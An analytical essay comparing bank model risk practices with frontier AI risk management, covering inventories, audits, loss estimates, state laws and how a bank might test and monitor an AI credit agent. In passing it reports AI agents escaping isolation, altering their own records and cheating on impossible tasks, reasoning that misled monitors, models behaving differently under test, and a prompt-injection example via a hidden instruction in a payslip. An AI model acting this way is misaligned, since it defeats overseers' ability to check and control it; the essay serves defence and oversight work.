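Frontier developers can't fully trust how their models behave in tests, or what they write for a monitor. Many bank methods partly avoid this problem because they check the company as well as the model. An auditor doesn't need to trust the model's output or test behaviour to find out whether anyone responds to an alarm. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk at SaferAI, argues in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that developers have been reinventing risk management in isolation.

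Murray accepts that AI risk is unusual because it changes every few months, often involves an adversary, ranges from harmful pictures to bioweapons, and falls largely on people outside the company. But trading desks also face fast-changing risks, and cybersecurity teams also face adversaries. The harm to outsiders is the biggest obstacle to using bank methods, which mostly protect the bank. A developer that adopts them has to count other people's losses as well as its own.

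### An inventory that includes internal models

A developer's inventory would cover released models, research models, customised versions, and the models that monitor other models. Each entry would list the model's owner, who can run it, which tools it can use, which safeguards are off, and its test results.

Internal models are the most important to include, since most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from an unreleased research model. The University of Oxford survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. Outsiders know much less about how developers decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one publicly.

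*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related document, a risk register, which lists dangers rather than models. Each entry gives the danger's owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and a plan for reducing that risk. If a developer with both lists found a flaw in its cyber safeguards, it could immediately look up every model that depends on them. Murray helped write both of these works, so their agreement with the article is not independent support for it.

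A model inventory is probably the easiest bank method to copy, and it's hard to see a good argument against it. A single training run can save hundreds of intermediate versions of a model, and listing them all would make the inventory useless. A sensible rule would be to list any version that staff can run outside the training process. The developer could find missing entries by comparing the inventory with records of what its computers are running.

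### Tiers based on consequences

Banks review a model more closely if a lot of business depends on it. Revenue would be a poor guide to how closely a frontier developer should review a model, since a research model that earns nothing might be able to attack other companies' computers.

Developers already sort models by capability in their safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who might use the model and what would stop them. For example, a developer might run two copies of the same weights. One answers customers' questions through a filter and has no tools. The other runs overnight inside the company, with no filter and permission to change the code that trains future models. Their capabilities are identical, but the second copy could do far more damage and needs a stricter review. A bank's concept of materiality, which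 includes a model's purpose, accounts for this difference better than a capability threshold does.

Capability should still set a minimum tier, because a thief could take the first copy and remove its filter.

The tiers also need a fixed scale. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times the original.

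### An independent challenger

Campos and colleagues want developers to appoint a chief risk officer who runs the risk process but makes none of the risky decisions. A central team would support the officer and challenge senior managers' reasoning. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no public sign that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee, or an internal audit function. The article's latest revision appears to date from 2024, so some developers may have added them since.

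Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final release decision together with the chief executive, which makes the role different from a chief risk officer's, though the two might look similar. Under the arrangement Campos and colleagues recommend, someone else would have to challenge both the officer and the chief executive.

A bank validator can rebuild a credit-scoring formula on an ordinary computer, but a challenger at a frontier developer needs access to an unreleased model, weeks of specialists' time and a lot of computing power. A product manager who controls any of these can weaken the review without openly interfering, so the challenger should have a separate budget. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, note that international standards call for sufficient resources for risk management, while most developers' frameworks mention them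 vaguely or not at all.

Murray also recommends a practice from finance in which each type of risk has an owner and the owners meet regularly as a committee. At a developer, the person responsible for biological risks might mention a new way to get past the model's refusals, and the person responsible for cyber risks could check whether it also works on cyber requests.

These changes are worth making, although the reviewers in the London Whale case were also formally independent of the traders. The challenger would need the power to delay a release, and the board would have to support that decision even when the delay was expensive.

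### Internal audit when models change quickly

As Schuett describes it, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust those reports. At a frontier developer, auditors could check whether staff ran every test the safety framework requires, attend meetings where researchers discuss worrying results, and give employees a confidential place to report problems.

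Frontier developers could also plant a false alarm during an internal test and measure how long someone with authority takes to stop the run. That exercise might have helped OpenAI, whose staff saw a real warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

An annual audit of a model could be out of date before the auditors finished it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days. They respond by dividing audits into three levels:

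- **Model:** whether dangerous-capability tests and refusals work. These findings go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round the safeguards.
- **System:** whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work. These change more slowly.
- **Governance:** who can approve a release, and how a concern reaches the board. This changes least.

A developer might therefore audit its governance once a year and its systems every quarter, and leave most model testing to specialists who work on each release. This answers the objection well, though Gomez and colleagues base their ratings on argument rather than measured results.

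Schuett also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, that audits can delay releases, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. In an earlier article, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett suggests that large technology companies should train their existing auditors in AI, while research laboratories should introduce internal audit to people who already understand AI. Gomez and colleagues also consider a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and controls how much sensitive information each one sees.

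Some developers may need internal auditors anyway. Campos and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have them. But internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, so a company could have excellent auditors who never look at how it monitors its AI agents.

### Models that share a flaw

Frontier developers have at least as much reason as banks to look for flaws that several models share, because they often build many models from the same base model, train them on the same data and grade them with the same automatic scorer. If that scorer rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, every model trained with it may learn to hide them.

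Monitors can share flaws too. If two monitors each miss 5% of sabotage attempts and their errors are independent, together they will miss 0.25%, or 25 attempts out of 10,000. If both run on the same underlying model and miss exactly the same attempts, they will miss 500. The developer can find out which figure is closer by running both monitors on the same planted attempts and counting how many both miss.

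Deciding whether the total risk is acceptable is harder. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to treat each risk as acceptable or unacceptable separately, often without explaining how to combine them. Five models that each have an independent 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of about 2.5% a year. Campos and colleagues would set an overall risk budget and divide it among capabilities.

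Adding risks together works best when the harms are similar. A developer that wanted one total for all harms would have to decide how many cases of discrimination are as bad as a small increase in the chance of a pandemic. The survey does not resolve this problem. For now, developers would do better to map what their models share than to calculate a single risk score.

### Putting a number on the loss

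Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers. If a customer owes $10,000 and has a 2% chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 45% of the balance after a default, the expected loss is:

2% × 45% × $10,000 = $90

The bank can check these inputs against its records. If 200 of 10,000 similar borrowers defaulted, the true default rate is probably between about 1.7% and 2.3%. With the other two inputs fixed, that puts the expected loss between $78 and $102. The economy may change, but past records give the bank a starting estimate.

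The same formula has much weaker inputs when the loss is a catastrophe caused by AI:

| Input | For a loan | For a catastrophic AI harm | Data on the AI harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | The customer defaults | An attack or loss of control occurs | No past catastrophes to count |
| Share lost | The part of the balance that the bank never recovers | The part of the possible damage that defences fail to prevent | Some evidence from exercises and smaller attacks |
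| Exposure | The balance owed | The people and property within reach | Rough estimates, with no contract to cap the loss |

Suppose an attack would destroy 10% of the $50 billion of property it could reach. The expected loss is $50 million a year if the annual probability of an attack is 1%, but only $50,000 if it is one in 100,000. A safeguard that halves the risk would therefore be worth $25 million a year at the higher probability and $25,000 at the lower one, and there may be no historical record to show which is closer to the truth.

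Researchers try to reduce this uncertainty by breaking an attack into steps. Murray and others, whose method Ziosi and colleagues describe, first estimate how often each step would succeed without AI. They then use benchmark scores and other evidence to estimate how a model would change those rates, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied this method to nine cyber risks. Other studies estimate how much AI reduces an attacker's costs at the hardest steps, or adapt methods engineers use for spacecraft and nuclear plants.

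For example, suppose 50 criminal groups a year try to attack hospitals. Without AI, each has a 10% chance of writing working malware and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of getting it into a hospital's network. A successful attack costs $4 million, so the expected loss is 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $4 million, or $4 million a year. If an AI model raises the two chances to 40% and 25%, the expected loss rises by $16 million to $20 million. Experts might disagree about the 40% figure and put it anywhere from 20% to 60%. The added loss would then be between $6 million and $26 million, a wide range but still narrow enough to help a developer choose safeguards.

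The method works for attacks on hospitals because criminals already carry them out and researchers can study them. There is far less data on loss of control, so expert judgement has to replace most of what is missing.

Critics also worry about false precision. Someone who reads that a model has a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster may forget that the figure came from guesses. Banks have made this mistake with much better data. In the financial crisis, some lost far more than their published capital estimates had allowed for.

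Campos and colleagues reply that a developer's choice of safeguards implies a limit on risk, even if the developer never writes one down. They recommend stating the limit openly and working backwards from it. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity test must have a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach that level, it has to pause. They admit that nobody can yet reliably calculate how test scores and security levels affect the chance of damage.

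They would also prefer regulators to set the limit, as in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. A frontier developer that sets its own limit has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one.

These estimates help developers compare safeguards and find the assumptions that matter most. They are not yet reliable enough to justify a release on their own, so a developer should publish the range and the reasons for it along with any single figure.

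### Three million clean tests

If a developer tests a model to avoid guessing how often it fails, a run of clean tests will only set an upper limit on the failure rate, as with the bank's agent. After a large number *n* of independent trials without a failure, that limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

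If each trial takes an hour and the developer runs 1,000 at a time, three million trials take 125 days, longer than the 110 days between major models. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three million slight variations on 300 situations may provide little more evidence than 300 trials.

Trials provide much less evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use. If it recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 30,000 of the three million trials provide evidence about real use. The developer could then rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, but not one in a million.

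Engineers in other industries use fault trees to avoid testing for such rare events directly. A fault tree traces a disaster back to the smaller failures that would have to happen first. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt sabotage, a monitor to miss it, and an access control to fail. If these events are independent and each has at most a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of all three is at most one in a million. The developer could support each one in 100 limit with 95% confidence if about 300 trials produced no failures, although its confidence that all three limits hold would be about 86%.

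That greatly reduces the testing needed, but only if the safeguards fail independently, and OpenAI's agents got past their isolation and also altered some of their own records. A developer therefore needs to test its safeguards together, against a strong model instructed to defeat all of them. The failure rate the developer can demonstrate will be higher than one in a million, but it will learn more about the danger it faces.

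### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws requiring some of these methods from large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue), though only California's is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
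| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

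The frameworks resemble a bank's model risk policy, and Davis Polk notes that New York will require developers to follow them as well as publish them. In California, the framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers there must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The summaries are confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which makes them similar to a bank's private reports to its supervisor. A developer will struggle to write them without a full inventory, although they don't amount to one themselves.

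Illinois's AI safety law comes closest to bank practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other or to agree on payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as a bank does with an outside reviewer.

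The auditor's task is also narrower than a bank validator's. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer followed its framework even if the framework's thresholds were too high. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls", although auditors must assess them in detail. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards. But Schuett found that internal auditors had no established methods for frontier AI, so the first auditors may have to develop much of the audit process themselves.

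The penalties are small too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest developers earn far more than that. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine would.

The incident reports could eventually help supply the missing loss data. The Senate's version of the Illinois law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Bankers learned about defaults from thousands of ordinary bad loans, and safety researchers could similarly learn from near misses. But the law's definition leaves out many early warnings.

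A federal bill would bring outside reviewers closer to the bank validator's role. The government would license independent verifiers to assess whether the largest developers' safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section*, a July 2026 summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A verifier could then reject a framework even if the developer had followed it perfectly, but someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

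## Which frontier testing methods do banks need, and can they use them?

Banks already have inventories, independent validators and examiners, but most of their tests are for models that produce estimates. The hypothetical bank's agent changes credit limits, so its validators also need ways to test actions. Frontier developers have spent several years working on such methods. American guidance neither directs banks to borrow them nor discourages banks from doing so.

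### A footnote in the American guidance

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. So the hypothetical bank has to govern its agent but gets no specific advice on how. When a customer asks for a $5,000 limit, the guidance covers only part of the decision, because it applies to the formula that scores her but not to the agent that acts on the score.

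*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to confront the risks, however fast the technology moves. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a column also in American Banker, objects that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have some usable tools even without new rules.

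Rapid change seems a better reason to revise the guidance often than to leave AI agents out of it. But the 2011 guidance lasted 15 years and banks built departments around its wording, so the agencies had some reason to fear getting the new wording wrong.

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking banks for evidence on model risk in general and generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request imposes no new rules. According to The Daily Record (2026), it was still only a plan in June, and regulators were questioning banks privately without yet being prescriptive. The agencies appear not to have issued the request by early December.

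### What examiners may ask

The OCC has since gone further on its own with a framework, issued on 4 November, that mainly covers the generative and agentic systems SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The OCC describes 16 components of good control, including permitted use, human oversight, privacy, outside vendors, testing and internal audit. It groups them under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, which is a sensible response to rapid change.

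The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the consequences of a failure, how much agency it has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. SR 26-2 would probably not cover that simple agent even without the footnote, because it also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

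The hypothetical bank's agent belongs in a high tier under this method because it makes lending decisions and carries them out itself before any employee reviews them. If the bank used the same language model to draft replies for staff to edit, the tier would be much lower. The bank could also lower the agent's tier by having it propose increases for a clerk to approve.

None of this is required. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Schroeder (2026) points out in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A validator who knows what an examiner may ask will want to have an answer ready before the examination.

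The OCC supervises only banks with a national charter. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. The playbook covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). That is especially useful for smaller banks, since federal agencies wrote SR 26-2 mainly for large ones. In February, the Treasury had also published an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services, which Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026) describes as the first two of six planned resources.

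Regulators elsewhere have mostly kept generative AI inside their general rules:

- **United Kingdom:** The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles define a model broadly enough to include qualitative outputs, such as text. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital.
- **Canada:** The banking regulator's Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, includes AI methods in its definition of a model. It takes effect in May 2027.
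- **Singapore:** In November 2025 the Monetary Authority proposed AI risk guidelines for financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and agents.

A bank with offices in London and New York might therefore treat the same agent as a model in one city but not in the other. Putting the agent in the model inventory everywhere would be simpler.

### What a bank can test without the developer

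Four methods from frontier testing are particularly relevant to the agent. The bank can do much of the work for each method itself, because it controls the tools, the customer accounts and the instructions given to the model.

| Method | What the bank can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Attack its own agent through the channels customers use | Results with the model's safeguards off, and attacks seen at other companies |
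| Agent tests with real tool permissions | Run the agent on a copy of its systems with fictional customers | Early access to new versions, and the model's full reasoning |
| Tests for rare, severe failures | Work out the worst possible loss and cap it | Evidence about the model's training and hidden tendencies, and failures seen elsewhere |
| Monitoring of actions | Record, delay or block every use of a tool | Signals from inside the model, and warnings about suspicious use |

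### Attacking the agent

A red team at the bank would pose as dishonest customers. One tester might claim to be a branch manager, and another might upload a payslip file containing a hidden instruction to the agent. The team should record whether each attack worked and what it obtained.

Suppose the testers make 500 attempts and persuade the agent to request an undeserved credit limit increase in 20 of them, each time on an account with a $3,000 limit. If the tool accepts any limit up to $50,000, those 20 attacks could yield $940,000 of extra credit (20 × $47,000). If the tool requires an employee to approve any increase above $2,000, they could yield at most $40,000 without that approval. The agent is equally easy to fool in both cases. The bank can add that rule to its own software in an afternoon, but it might wait months for a model that is harder to fool.

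The Morrison Foerster summary of the OCC framework says a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of what attackers can target. It also mentions outside agents that use a bank's channels. A customer's AI agent could send the bank a thousand versions of the same request overnight. The red team should therefore test with software as well as people, and the bank should limit how many requests one account can make in a given period.

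The bank doesn't need to repeat the developer's testing for biological weapons risks. A customer might still ask the agent to write malicious software, but the bank can block requests unrelated to banking and rely on the developer's safeguards for any that get through. The developer may also know how the model behaves with those safeguards off and which attacks have just started working at other companies, which the bank can't easily find out itself.

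### Testing with real permissions

A conversation can look perfect while the agent does something wrong. To catch this, the bank can build a copy of its systems, fill it with fictional customers, and give the agent the same tools and permissions it has in real use. After each test, a program compares the account records with what they should be.

For example, the agent asks a tool to add $2,000 to a $3,000 limit. The tool makes the change, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again. It then tells the customer that her new limit is $5,000, but the recorded limit is $7,000. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would see nothing wrong. The fix is to make the tool set the limit to a stated total, so that a repeated request doesn't raise it again.

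Some of the tasks should be impossible, because OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not complete a task. The bank should give its agent a complaint that it has no permission to resolve. The correct result is that the agent leaves the complaint open and messages an employee. The test system must also have no connection to real accounts or the open internet. The bank should verify this, because Anthropic's accidental intrusions happened when testers wrongly believed that a test system was isolated.

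The bank can also use Anthropic's method of rerunning a model with some of the evidence changed. Suppose the agent raised a customer's limit after she mentioned a new job. The bank reruns the decision 100 times with her full message and 100 times without the sentence about the job. If the agent approves the increase 97 times with the sentence and 96 times without it, the job probably made little difference, whatever reason the agent gave her. The bank needs only ordinary access to the model, but the rerun will be less exact if the bank can't see or restore the model's hidden reasoning.

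These tests are most useful when the developer changes the model. Suppose the old version made errors in eight of 400 tasks and the new one makes errors in 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% or 3% of the time, so the bank should keep the old version for now. With 50 tasks, the same error rates would mean one error against two or three, which is almost no evidence that the new version is worse. A bank therefore needs a fairly large set of tests and enough notice to run them before the switch.

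### Planning for a failure nobody has seen

Clean test results are weak evidence against rare failures, and a bank can't run millions of tests on every new version. But it can limit the damage from a failure without knowing how likely it is.

Suppose the agent can handle 600 requests an hour, and nobody checks its work between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. If something made it approve every request, at up to $2,000 each, it could grant 600 × 12 × $2,000, or $14.4 million, of new credit by morning. If the bank's software stops all increases once the night's total reaches $500,000, the agent can grant no more than that. Bank risk staff will find this kind of calculation familiar, since they already ask what a severe recession would do to a loan book without first agreeing on how likely the recession is. It also fits the OCC's emphasis on consequences.

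Caps work less well for harm that can't simply be added up. One leaked address could endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent partner. The bank should make that kind of failure impossible where it can, for example by giving the agent no access to addresses.

The developer can estimate how often rare failures happen much better than a single bank can. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in ten million requests, a bank that handles a million requests a year should expect one case in ten years. A developer whose customers together make a billion such requests a year should expect to see about 100 cases a year, if customers report them or the developer can detect them. It could warn every bank after the first few. Banks could also pool their own cases. Anand and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has urged corporate leaders to join a US-focused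 industry group on AI risks. Keeping a shared record of agent failures would be a good use of such a group.

Evidence about a model's hidden aims is harder to share. A bank can test whether its agent behaves well with credit limits, but it can't examine the model's internal workings or how the developer trained it. If a model with hidden aims behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the bank has little hope of discovering those aims alone. It can only keep the agent's permissions narrow enough to limit the damage if it has misjudged the model.

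### Watching what the agent does

Monitoring is the method banks are best placed to use, because every action an agent takes passes through the bank's own software. That software can record each request before carrying it out, in a log the agent can't edit. The bank usually can't see everything a developer's monitor can, such as the model's full reasoning or internal activity. This matters less than it might seem, because written reasoning can mislead monitors, as it did one set of Anthropic's, and the bank can still see actions such as a change to a credit limit.

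The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. If the agent changes 2,000 limits a day and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing every change would take 100 hours a day. That is the work of about 13 full-time employees, who could cost more than the agent saves. Reviewing only the 200 largest increases would take ten hours a day.

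For the other 1,800, the bank could delay each increase until the next morning. An employee who noticed at 7 a.m. that approvals had tripled overnight could then cancel them before anyone spent the money. Without the delay, customers could spend it before the employee "on the loop" had a chance to intervene. Waiting a few hours seems a minor inconvenience for most customers, but it could matter to someone trying to pay a hospital.

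People also get careless when they approve hundreds of sensible proposals in a row. The bank can measure this by inserting some bad ones. If staff catch only 18 of 30, the bank should assume their review will stop perhaps 60% of such errors.

The OCC framework suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. The hypothetical bank needs both. A dashboard showing that 99.9% of changes were correct would not show whether the two wrong changes a day were minor $50 errors or serious ones that exposed a customer's account to a stranger.

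### What the developer won't tell the validator

All these tests treat the language model as a black box, but bank validators normally want to examine how a model works. In SR 26-2, the agencies describe sound practice for a bought model as understanding its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, though they acknowledge that the vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology. Neither passage formally applies to the model inside the agent, but a validator following her usual practice will ask the developer for the same information and probably not get it.

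Frontier developers keep most details of their training data secret, partly to protect them from competitors and partly because of copyright lawsuits. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. These disclosures help a little, but full disclosure might not help much more. A validator who can notice that rural borrowers are missing from 200,000 old loans still can't read trillions of words and work out how the model will treat a customer's payslip.

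A system card doesn't fill the gap, because the developer wrote it to answer other questions. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often the model resisted hidden instructions in OpenAI's tests, but the bank has to measure for itself whether the model confuses weekly and monthly pay, whether it refuses customers who write imperfect English, and whether it follows the bank's lending policy after a long and angry conversation. The card is still useful for choosing between models and deciding where to test hardest.

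Banks have dealt with vendor secrecy before. For decades they have bought credit scores without seeing the full formula, and they validate those scores through outcomes analysis on their own borrowers, which the agencies also recommend for vendor models. The same method suits narrow parts of the agent's job, such as reading an income from a document, where the bank can check 1,000 answers. It works less well for the rest of the job because the agent, unlike a credit score, can message customers, and its vendor may replace the model every few months.

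The timing alone is awkward. If validation takes six weeks and the developer brings out a new model every 16, the bank will spend more than a third of the time between releases validating. It can skip some releases, but only until the developer retires the version it uses. Contracts could therefore help more than disclosure. The bank could ask for:

- the right to stay on a fixed version for a stated period, perhaps a year
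- at least 60 days' notice before that version changes or disappears
- prompt warning of serious failures or successful attacks at other customers
- a named person at the developer who will investigate when the bank's tests find something strange.

A very large bank might get all four, but a small one will probably have to accept standard terms. It may also buy its agent from a software company that has itself accepted the developer's standard terms. A regulator or an industry group could negotiate for many small banks at once. Until then, a small bank's best protection is to limit the agent's permissions and have a way to serve customers without it.

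### Should safety staff work at banks?

Building these tests takes people who know how to red-team an agent, and they are scarce. Most of the best-known jobs in the field are at frontier developers. One argument on AI safety forums in 2026 was that safety staff should work wherever organisations deploy AI.

At the hypothetical bank, the lost confirmation that left a customer with a $7,000 limit came from how the agent and the bank's tool worked together. The developer's researchers could not have found it, because they have never seen the tool. Someone inside the bank could also get the overnight cap installed and advise the bank not to buy a model at all. A developer may listen more readily to a customer threatening to cancel a large contract than to its own safety team.

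One argument for concentrating staff at developers is that only people there can routinely change how a model is trained, study unreleased versions or stop a dangerous experiment. No bank employee could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Another argument is that improvements made at a developer reach every customer. If a researcher makes a model slightly harder to fool and saves each of 1,000 banks $20,000 a year, the total is $20 million. The same researcher at one bank might save it $1 million. Some researchers also believe advanced AI could kill everyone. If they are right, moving one of the few people working to prevent that to a credit card business would be a serious mistake.

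These arguments mostly concern different kinds of specialist. Someone who studies how training produces unwanted goals needs the models and computers of a developer, or of an institute with good access, and could make little use of those skills at a bank. But a bank can get valuable work within a week from someone who is good at breaking AI agents. It could hire one or two such people into its model risk group, where they would be independent of the card business and work with colleagues who understand lending, and teach its existing validators the other skills it needs. Most of what the validators need to learn is software testing, which is a much more common skill than alignment research.

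A bank too small to hire its own testers could share a team with other banks, as banks already share information about fraud. The team could maintain a common set of attacks and test systems, and each bank could add its own tools and policies. The team would need to keep some tests private, because a developer that saw them all could train its models to pass them.

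## Where do disagreements about scope stop cooperation?

A testing team shared between banks would soon have to argue about what to test, because reasonable requests would compete for a single budget. Model risk managers would want it to attack credit agents, and responsible-AI reviewers would want it to compare how those agents treat different customers. A frontier safety researcher, if included, would want it to look for signs that the underlying model hides its behaviour.

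### Four disagreements

A bank and an AI developer may not agree on what they are reviewing. The bank approves a model for one use, while the developer tests the weights for dangers that could arise in any use, so they struggle to reuse each other's evidence. If the developer ran 10,000 tests and only 40 involved customer accounts, the bank would learn little from the rest, and the developer would learn little about cyberattacks from 400 bank tests of credit limit requests.

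The three groups also count different people's losses, so they can't agree on what to fix first. Suppose one fault in an agent costs the bank $300,000 a year. Another wrongly denies credit to 400 customers, which costs the bank $20,000 in lost interest and each customer $900. A reviewer who counts only the bank's losses would fix the first fault first, but one who also counts the customers' losses would start with the wrongful denials, which cost $380,000 in total. A frontier safety researcher might first fix a small gap in the agent's permissions, because a more capable model could one day use it to do far more damage.

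Disagreement about when harm will come makes it hard to fund work jointly. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* quotes the policy analyst Jaret Seiberg, who did not see a systemic crisis from Mythos as "imminent". By October an executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of worries about major damage to banks and markets within six months. A bank that budgets a year at a time will pay to prevent damage expected within six months, but it has much less reason to fund research on models that might exist in five years, even if starting that research in five years would be too late.

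Finally, some risk remains after everyone has added their safeguards, and it is often unclear who has accepted it. The developer can point out that the bank chose the agent's tools, and the bank can reply that it has never seen the training data. Until they settle this, neither has a clear duty to warn the other. This disagreement is probably the most damaging of the four, because the two sides could handle the other three by dividing up the work.

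### Five faults in one agent

The table below shows who would look for each of five possible faults in the hypothetical bank's agent if the bank chose to validate agents even though the American guidance leaves them out.

| Fault | Model risk manager | Responsible-AI team | Developer's safety researchers | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent invents a fee | Yes | Yes | Only as part of general tests for false statements | The bank |
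| It gives one protected group lower limits | Only if fines or lost business could follow | Yes | Only as part of general tests for bias | The responsible-AI team |
| An outsider's message makes it act | Perhaps, with the bank's security staff | Yes, if its reviews resemble Microsoft's | Yes | The bank and the developer |
| The underlying model behaves better under test than in use | No | No | Yes, for severe harms | The developer, in part |
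| Many banks using the same model fail together | No | No | No | Nobody |

The bank needs to do little more about the invented fee than decide who checks for it. If each group at the bank assumes that the other has compared the agent's answers with the fee schedule, the agent could tell hundreds of customers that they owe a $35 fee that doesn't exist. Unequal limits would clearly be the responsible-AI team's job, but a small bank may not have such a team.

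The developer and the bank can work fairly well together on dealing with an outsider's message that tries to fool an AI agent, and neither has to wait for the other. The developer can make the model harder to fool, and the bank can limit what a fooled agent can do.

The fault that appears only outside tests is harder to cooperate on. Developers look for it because a model might hide an ability to carry out sabotage, but a model that handles fictional customers carefully and real ones carelessly would never come near a catastrophic threshold. If the agent made errors in 10 of 1,000 test cases and staff then found errors in 40 of 1,000 real ones, the bank could notice the difference, but the reason may be that real customers send harder requests. The bank would need the developer's help to find out whether the model had recognised the tests, and the developer might not consider a few wrong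 credit limits worth investigating.

Nobody in the three professions is responsible for the last fault. The hypothetical bank capped the credit its agent could grant overnight at $500,000. If 1,000 banks had the same cap and the same faulty model, their agents could grant $500 million by morning without any bank exceeding its limit. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements describes banks and payment systems as among the most densely interconnected parts of the economy, so trouble at many banks would do more damage than their individual losses added together.

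Bank supervisors come closest to being responsible for the risk of too many banks depending on the same model. They can ask every bank which models it uses, and laws in the EU and Britain let financial regulators oversee suppliers that many institutions depend on. Those powers could cover a frontier developer. But someone would still have to decide how many banks are too many for one model, and what to do when that limit is reached.

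### Is AI a model risk or an enterprise risk?

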